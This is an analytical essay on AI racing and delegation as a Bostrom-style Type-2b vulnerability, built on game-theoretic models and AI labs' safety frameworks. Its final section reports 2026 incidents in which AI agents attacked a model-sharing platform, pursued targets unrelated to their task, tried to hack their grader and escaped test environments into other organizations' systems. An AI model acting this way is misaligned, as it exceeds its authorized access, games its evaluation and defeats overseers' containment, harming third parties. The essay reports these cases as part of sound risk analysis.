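# AI Racing and Incremental Delegation to AI as a Type-2b Vulnerability

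## What is a Type-2b vulnerability?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that technological progress will eventually give humanity a capability that makes the ruin of civilization likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the ways it could come true into four types. In Type-2b, a very large number of people or organizations each do a little damage for everyday reasons, and the damage adds up to catastrophe, though none of them sets out to destroy anything or could cause the catastrophe alone. Pollution is a familiar example. Some worries about artificial intelligence (AI) resemble this pattern, but judging whether they are Type-2b vulnerabilities requires an exact definition.

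### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and people have drawn many. Gray balls do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and he counts the atomic bomb among them. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

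Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of this luck. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. A ban on physics research would not have kept the secret for long. Because glass and batteries are everywhere, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would sooner or later have started destroying cities.

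"Technology" here includes institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines, so a new way of running a company or a ministry could in principle be a black ball.

In the precise version of the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

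1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to rule out illegal acts by individuals and small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a dependable way to solve coordination problems between countries or to protect shared resources, especially where states see their vital security at stake.
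3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses it to mean that and also states' incomplete control over the people within them. For example, murders still happen in well-run states that try to prevent them.

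"Devastation" also has a threshold. It means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two World Wars and the Spanish Flu. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and economies regained most of that loss in a few years.

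Bostrom sets the bar high, but well below extinction, because he wants to know what kind of disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as far heavier surveillance or a world government. He thinks something short of extinction would be enough. He also mentions a stricter version, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its future. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns such catastrophes.

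Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says the evidence gives nobody good grounds for confidence that it is false. Even if it is true, catastrophe is avoidable, because the world could "stabilize" a vulnerability by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen praises the decision to leave the matter open, because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also describes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. Nielsen also advises readers to consider Bostrom's hypothesis on its own merits before bringing in superintelligent AI. That is sensible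 here, because almost any worry about technology could fit one of Bostrom's types if the types are read loosely.

### The four types

A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, the technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. A technology does qualify if it lets the same group make, in a year, a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

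In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors can each devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The superpower that struck first would escape mostly unharmed, or might believe it would. Each would know that the other could reason the same way, and this mutual fear could be enough to start a war.

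Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") covers hidden risks. For example, a physics experiment might unexpectedly set off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Bostrom reserves this type for cases of bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly.

He distinguishes it from a similar-looking case. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first. Bostrom treats this as a form of Type-2a in which the harm is a risk externality, a risk that one actor creates and others bear. So in his scheme an act can count as damaging because it risks disaster, even if none occurs.

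In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and together their actions devastate civilization. Like the definition of Type-2a, this one assumes that the world is still in its semi-anarchic state. In both Type-2 cases, most people in the same position would be tempted to do the same thing, whereas only someone with very unusual values would want to blow up a city. Types 2a and 2b differ in how much damage one actor can do alone. A superpower can launch a ruinous first strike, while a single motorist adds only slightly to global warming.

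The Type-2b definition breaks down into five conditions, and a candidate can fail any one of them while passing the rest.

1. Many actors. Bostrom writes of "a great many" and calls them individually insignificant, but he gives no number. In a separate, stylized example about income, devastation follows once half of humanity takes part.
2. Ordinary incentives. The reasons for acting have wide appeal, such as money, status or convenience. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive cars or fell trees chose to.
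3. Slight damage per act. Each act contributes only a little to the problem.
4. Devastation in sum. All the acts together reach the threshold of 15 per cent of the population or 50 per cent of GDP, or something as bad. A serious harm that stops short of it does not qualify.
5. The semi-anarchic default condition. The incentives operate in a world with weak preventive policing and weak global governance. If existing institutions would reliably stop the acts, there is no vulnerability.

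### Worse global warming

Bostrom's example is a worse version of actual climate change. The forecasts he cites typically put warming by 2100 at between 3 and 4.5 °C without significant action to cut emissions. He then supposes a higher transient climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface warms over the medium term after a change such as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. If it had been several times its real value, the world would have faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Fossil fuels could also have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and technically harder.

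The timing could also have been worse. Greenhouse gases could have built up with little visible harm before temperatures suddenly shot up. Bostrom also stipulates that geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) is infeasible, because he suspects that if it were feasible, even severe warming might not threaten civilization.

Higher climate sensitivity raises the total damage without changing what drivers or power station operators do, or why. Cheap fuel strengthens the incentive to burn it. The quiet first phase makes a timely response less likely, because people don't feel the harm until most of the harmful acts have already happened.

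Bostrom concedes that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet that sensitive to carbon dioxide. The concentration was about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, compared with roughly 410 when he wrote, and would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He offers a variant closer to reality that uses chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that hardly occur in nature. Countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol because they destroy the ozone layer, but they are also very potent greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them than it did, and their effects on the climate might have been delayed and cumulative.

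One actor who decides to be more cautious does, in Bostrom's words, "basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability. But a remedy doesn't have to prevent every harmful act, as it would with easy nukes. Emissions, for example, take time to reach dangerous levels, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. Getting states to cooperate is harder, because even a government that could enforce any rule might prefer to let other countries make the sacrifices.

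Some Type-2b cases are harder to stop. Bostrom also describes a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join and becomes more formidable with each recruit. Stopping such a mob could take much closer surveillance and control of individuals.

### How small a gain would be enough?

Bostrom uses a stylized case to show how little temptation a Type-2b disaster might need. In this case, almost everyone on Earth can take a private action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but if half the world's population takes it, the combined effect devastates civilization. Few people would bother at X = 0, but more would give in as X rises, until at some critical value X\* half of humanity does. Bostrom thinks X\* is plausibly small, "perhaps less than 1 per cent".

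For humanity as a whole, the harm far outweighs the savings. If half of a population of N take the action and world income falls by 50 per cent, each taker accounts for the loss of one average income every year for a decade or more, against a yearly saving of 1 per cent. If the devastation takes the form of deaths, 0.15N deaths divided among 0.5N takers comes to 0.3 deaths each. "Slightly damaging" therefore has to mean slight compared with the fate of civilization, not necessarily trivial. Yet almost none of the harm that a taker adds falls on that taker, and a single abstention would almost never decide whether the total reached half.

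Bostrom chose a figure as low as 1 per cent because most people give very little to help distant strangers, which suggests that they would not forgo much to spare them harm. More recent figures fit his guess. The Charities Aid Foundation (CAF) surveys giving around the world, and its *Donor Insights* put average giving in 2025 at 1 per cent of income, with 0.6 per cent in Europe and 1.6 per cent in Africa. This average overstates what people give to help distant strangers, because it includes religious giving and money handed directly to someone in need, and only 38 per cent of the value goes to charities. Four people in ten gave nothing, so the median person, whose choice decides whether half of humanity yields, probably gives less than the average.

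Bostrom acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Many people see a moral difference between doing harm and failing to help. They might give up much more than 1 per cent to avoid contributing to a disaster, even if they would never donate as much to prevent one.

Experiments on active harm are more directly relevant. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mainly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy laboratory mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent accepted. Others decided in groups of eight, under a rule that all eight mice would die if even one member accepted, and 58.6 per cent of them did. At that rate, the chance that a whole group refuses is below one in a thousand, and every mouse in the group condition died.

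Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. The €10 has a value of 1, c is the moral cost a person attaches to the deaths, and p is that person's estimate of the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money whenever c ≤ 1/p. Such a person refuses if c exceeds 1 when deciding alone (p = 1), but only if c exceeds 10 when p = 0.1. Among billions of people p could be close to zero, and then almost nobody would refuse except those who do so on principle, estimated in the model at 13.6 per cent of the subjects in the group condition.

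The mouse experiment still differs from Bostrom's case. In the experiment, one taker was enough to kill all the mice, so further takers did no additional harm, whereas in his case every extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming.

Spreading the harm over many victims also seems to weaken restraint. *Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers' summary of an experiment with 640 students, describes a game in which half the participants could each take up to half the earnings of 16 others, about €100 in total. More than half of those who could take money took the maximum, and almost all took something. The same students voluntarily shared money when they faced a single partner. The participants who could take money knew exactly what their choice would do, so the result concerns the number of victims, not the feeling that one's own act makes no difference. Neither experiment measures X\*,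 and €100 may be well over 1 per cent of a student's yearly income. But both make a low value of X\* more plausible than it would seem from ordinary kindness between two people.

Greater altruism would help only in a narrow range of cases. If a vast moral improvement doubled X\* from 1 to 2 per cent, it would avert calamity only where the private gain lies between those two figures. The world was already safe when the gain was below 1 per cent, and half of humanity would still take the act if it were above 2 per cent.

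### Racing and delegation

Racing is one of two processes in AI that are candidates for this type. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models compete for customers, investment and standing. Each can move faster by cutting its safety margin, meaning the testing, delay, safeguards and oversight it would drop if speed were all that mattered. A single cut may raise the risk of a catastrophe very little, but other companies may respond with cuts of their own. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence only in a note, and he classifies it as Type-2a.

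The other process is delegation, the transfer of tasks, reviews and decisions from people to AI systems. A firm might let a system answer its customers, then check its contracts, and eventually choose its suppliers. A government office might let one sort applications and later decide them. Each step saves somebody time or money. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes how, even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, people "voluntarily grant them more and more power" until the systems control the future. Nobody has to intend that result. Racing or delegation counts as a Type-2b vulnerability if it meets all five conditions at once.

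## Why would competing AI developers each accept a thinner safety margin?

Even a developer that isn't reckless may cut its safety margin if it gains more from speed than it expects to lose from the extra danger. Competition can create that situation even when every developer would prefer that all of them were careful, as a small example with two labs shows.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100, such as market leadership, and each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Each lab can be careful and keep its full safety margin, or be hasty and drop part of it. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both labs are careful, and each hasty lab adds 2 percentage points.

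If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. If only one speeds up, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 60, while its careful rival can expect 0.2 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 0. If both speed up, the risk is 4 per cent and each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 10.

| Expected payoff to a lab | Rival is careful | Rival hastens |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Lab hastens | 60 | 10 |

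A lab gets 10 more by hastening, whatever the other lab does. Both labs therefore hasten and get 10 each, although they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Haste raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, and adds 20 to its expected losses from catastrophe. But the rival's expected gain from winning falls by the same 30, and the rival also bears a risk externality, an expected loss of 20 from a risk it did nothing to create. The table leaves out the harm to people outside both labs.

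If a catastrophe would instead lose each lab 2,000, haste still gains a lab 30 but adds 40 in expected losses. Care is then better against both a careful rival (50 rather than 40) and a hasty one (−20 rather than −30). Care becomes the better choice once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1,500. Whether competing labs choose haste therefore also depends on the size of the prize, the added risk and how much of the harm each lab would suffer itself.

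A lab could also make the same cut gradually, in ten steps that each add 0.2 points of risk and 3 points to its chance of winning. Each step gains the lab 3 and loses it 2, so a lab that would make the whole cut would also take every step. Bostrom's definition of a Type-2b vulnerability requires this kind of incentive, an everyday commercial reason to do a little damage.

### More rivals and more information

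Formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

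A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds a chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en. Safety falls as n rises because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions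 matter. People in the mouse experiment behaved similarly when they were less likely to decide the outcome.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case with full enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of 2.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

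More teams mean more danger in every row, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

More knowledge also increases the danger in this example. With two teams, it raises the probability of disaster from zero to 42 per cent, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others until no team wants to reduce them further.

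That warning about information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to let luck play a part. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may cut safety sharply if they are close, or compete less if they are far apart. In this model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly decides the race. When luck matters more, public information makes the race safer.

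The number of competitors also matters when money and computing power are scarce. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

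### When firms can slow down together

In the two-lab example and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each competitor chooses once. Real companies can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximizing firms that can respond to each other in this way would hold back without any government telling them to.

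Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

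Fudenberg and Koh compare two courses. In racing, both firms always go at top speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind catches up while the leader chooses when to wait for it, and the two then advance together along the safety threshold. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race away from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
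- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Racing together instead of pacing together gives both firms extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both earn more by racing, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. An agreement to slow down would then lower their expected profits, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing harms people outside the firms, but the calculation doesn't include that harm.

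A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Racing can therefore still be the best reply to a racing rival at a hazard where both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, per unit of initial profit. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races.

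Each firm's best choice in this middle region depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and otherwise settle for a rabbit each. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, derives the same pattern from simpler assumptions. If nobody builds the most powerful AI, everyone gets 0. A sole builder gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so if its rival holds back, a side does better to hold back too once p exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. But a side that expects its rival to build will build too, so each side needs assurance that the other will hold back.

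In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress, greater hazard and more patience all favor pacing. But if safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to danger.

### What rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and only deployed capabilities are visible, earn money and create risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

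When the hazard is intermediate, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Regardless of the lag, they can sustain it when the hazard is high but not when it is low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal models, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag.

Transparency helps when firms can observe and respond to each other's pace. Each firm then has a reason to stay slow, because if it sped up, a rival would soon do the same. Transparency usually did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how close the race is but can't make their own restraint conditional on anyone else's.

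Speed of detection is also central to an earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a finite level of technology, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. If they find out slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

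Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can backfire at first, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

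In a January 2026 discussion at the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor paused too, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### How much does competition speed things up?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

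Labs in this model hurry for two main reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, when one of the three labs speeds up, it endangers all three equally but counts only its own loss, a third of the industry's. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would reflect the whole loss and give no lab a head start.

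| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts a thinner safety margin because it demands more safety in return for a month's delay than it would under a common rule. Under a common rule, labs accept another month if it lowers the total hazard over the takeoff by 0.25 per cent, enough to offset the loss from receiving their payoff later. A racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 points come from the same delayed payoff, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

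If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This reduction is small given that the lab gives up the race, but it is far more than the "basically nothing" that one cautious actor achieves in Bostrom's account of Type-2b.

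Labs offset some of the benefit of extra safety work by going faster when risk falls. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race in this model.

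The 18 months and the 75 per cent probability are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the research share at 50 per cent, then adjusts the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose that share. He uses the model to calculate how strong the contest must be to explain that speed, and how much slower the labs would go under a common rule. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of the value at stake for the labs, that computing power doubles every six months and that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

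The least certain input may be how much extra time improves safety. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure comes from the same worked example, where it is a judgment about a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes it also applies to a pause. If time brought no safety knowledge, a longer takeoff would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

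Gan also reruns the model with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing lab accepts a month's delay for a hazard reduction of 1.7 per cent instead of 8.3.

The share of the gap that the contest explains also falls, from 65 per cent to 44 per cent. Both figures are averages, because the contest and the hazard externality magnify each other and the share depends on which one Gan removes first. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 per cent, no contest would be strong enough to make labs choose the 50 per cent research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The direction of his results is therefore more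 credible than any of the particular numbers.

### Is racing inevitable?

In the two-lab example, a severe enough catastrophe makes both labs careful, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a greater hazard makes pacing easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In Tan's model, two players are already racing to deploy an AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and that of a follower with no share of the prize is −(1 − π)D.

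A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys, so that loss cancels out when the player compares the two options. The player deploys whenever the prize V exceeds I/π, where I is the deployment cost and π is the chance of safety, however large the catastrophe's cost D is. With a prize of 50, a 90 per cent chance of safety, a deployment cost of 9 and a catastrophe that costs 1,000, deploying is worth 45 − 100 − 9 = −64, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100. If the catastrophe costs 2,000, the values are −164 and −200, and deploying is still better by 36.

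Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 10 to about 121. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper end to about 232.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a stronger reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, it expects to lose 200 by letting the rival go first. The perceived advantage of deploying first is then 136 instead of 36, and it grows with the size of the feared catastrophe.

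These results depend on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes the rival deploys anyway and creates the same risk, so waiting saves nobody. The forum post similarly assumes that only the winner's AI determines whether there is a catastrophe, so a side that expects its rival to build has no reason to hold back. In the two-lab example, each lab adds its own 2 points of risk, so a careful lab makes the world somewhat safer even if its rival is hasty.

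Tan also leaves out the case in which both players hold back, which would give each 0 instead of −64. He says this is because the model describes a race already under way. He acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race does, finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. His conclusion is plausible for the final stage of a winner-takes-all race, but less so for an industry whose members can still observe and respond to one another. Even in his model, the reason to rush disappears if the follower gets half the prize.

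The models also differ in how much a catastrophe would harm a developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it only ends the firms' profits, and they point out that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier. Gan likewise counts only the labs' own stakes. Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival. All of these assumptions make racing more attractive than it would be in a model where executives also fear for their own lives and families.

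Most of the models assume evenly matched competitors, but the leading AI companies are not identical. *Racing to the Precipice* lets capabilities vary and finds that a clear lead makes the leading team safer when everyone can see it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, also covers unequal competitors. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

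Nearly all of these models also assume that competitors know how dangerous their choices are. Real developers disagree about this, and one optimist can be enough to raise the risk for everyone, even if the others stay careful. In the earlier example, a catastrophe costs each of the two labs 2,000, and both stay careful if they know that rushing adds 2 percentage points of risk. But a lab that believes rushing adds only 1 point expects to lose 20 and gain 30, so it rushes. The better-informed lab still does best by staying careful, but its expected payoff falls from 50 to −20.

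## Have AI developers cut safety margins because of competition?

The leading developers have reserved the right to relax some safeguards if rivals lack them, and OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it allows for safety tests. There is partial evidence that safety margins have shrunk and that competition caused this, but hardly any that each cut was small.

Showing that a safety margin has shrunk requires comparing a developer's tests, delays and safeguards before and after a change. Calendar time can be a misleading measure, because four weeks of testing is a smaller margin for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that can barely write code. But automated tests may also do in a day what used to take testers a week.

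A developer might drop a safeguard for reasons other than competition. The safeguard might not work, executives might misjudge the danger, or the developer might want to save money, as a monopolist also would. The strongest evidence that competition caused a cut would be the developer naming its rivals as the reason, or the cut coming soon after a rival's release.

The size of a cut in safety margins is how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe. Measuring it would require estimating the risk with and without the safeguard.

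### What the safety frameworks allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires when a model has them. All three frameworks have included provisions about other developers' conduct.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version set a lower bar. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk,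 including from its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept the clause in its March and May 2025 revisions.

The clause applies the reasoning behind a Type-2b vulnerability to a developer's own safeguards. A motorist could use the same words to defend one more car journey, although the developer also promises to lobby for regulation, which most motorists don't.

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also dropped its earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. Time magazine reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told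 the magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* on how it might respond if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The first version, published in December 2023, had no such clause. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

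The last condition limits how far OpenAI can cut safety margins, but the limit depends on what the rival does. If every careful developer followed the same rule, each would only have to be safer than the least careful developer overall.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 makes the broader reservation that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argues that some precautions do society little good unless every comparable developer takes them. This is convincing for precautions against theft, because securing one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another. It is less convincing for precautions against a developer losing control of its own model, which remove one source of danger whatever rivals do.

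These clauses show that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but not that any company has used the permission. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI uses it, since the company has to announce it.

### Shorter tests and unheeded warnings

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models, instead of the months they had before. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much of the lost time was safety margin without knowing what the shorter tests missed.

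The incidents of 2026 are more alarming, but harder to attribute to competition. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its performance. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

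An incident like this shows that a safety margin was too thin, but it doesn't show that anyone cut it. Containment that was adequate for last year's model can fail with this year's even if nobody has removed a safeguard. In that case, the decision that matters is the one to keep building more capable models before containment has caught up.

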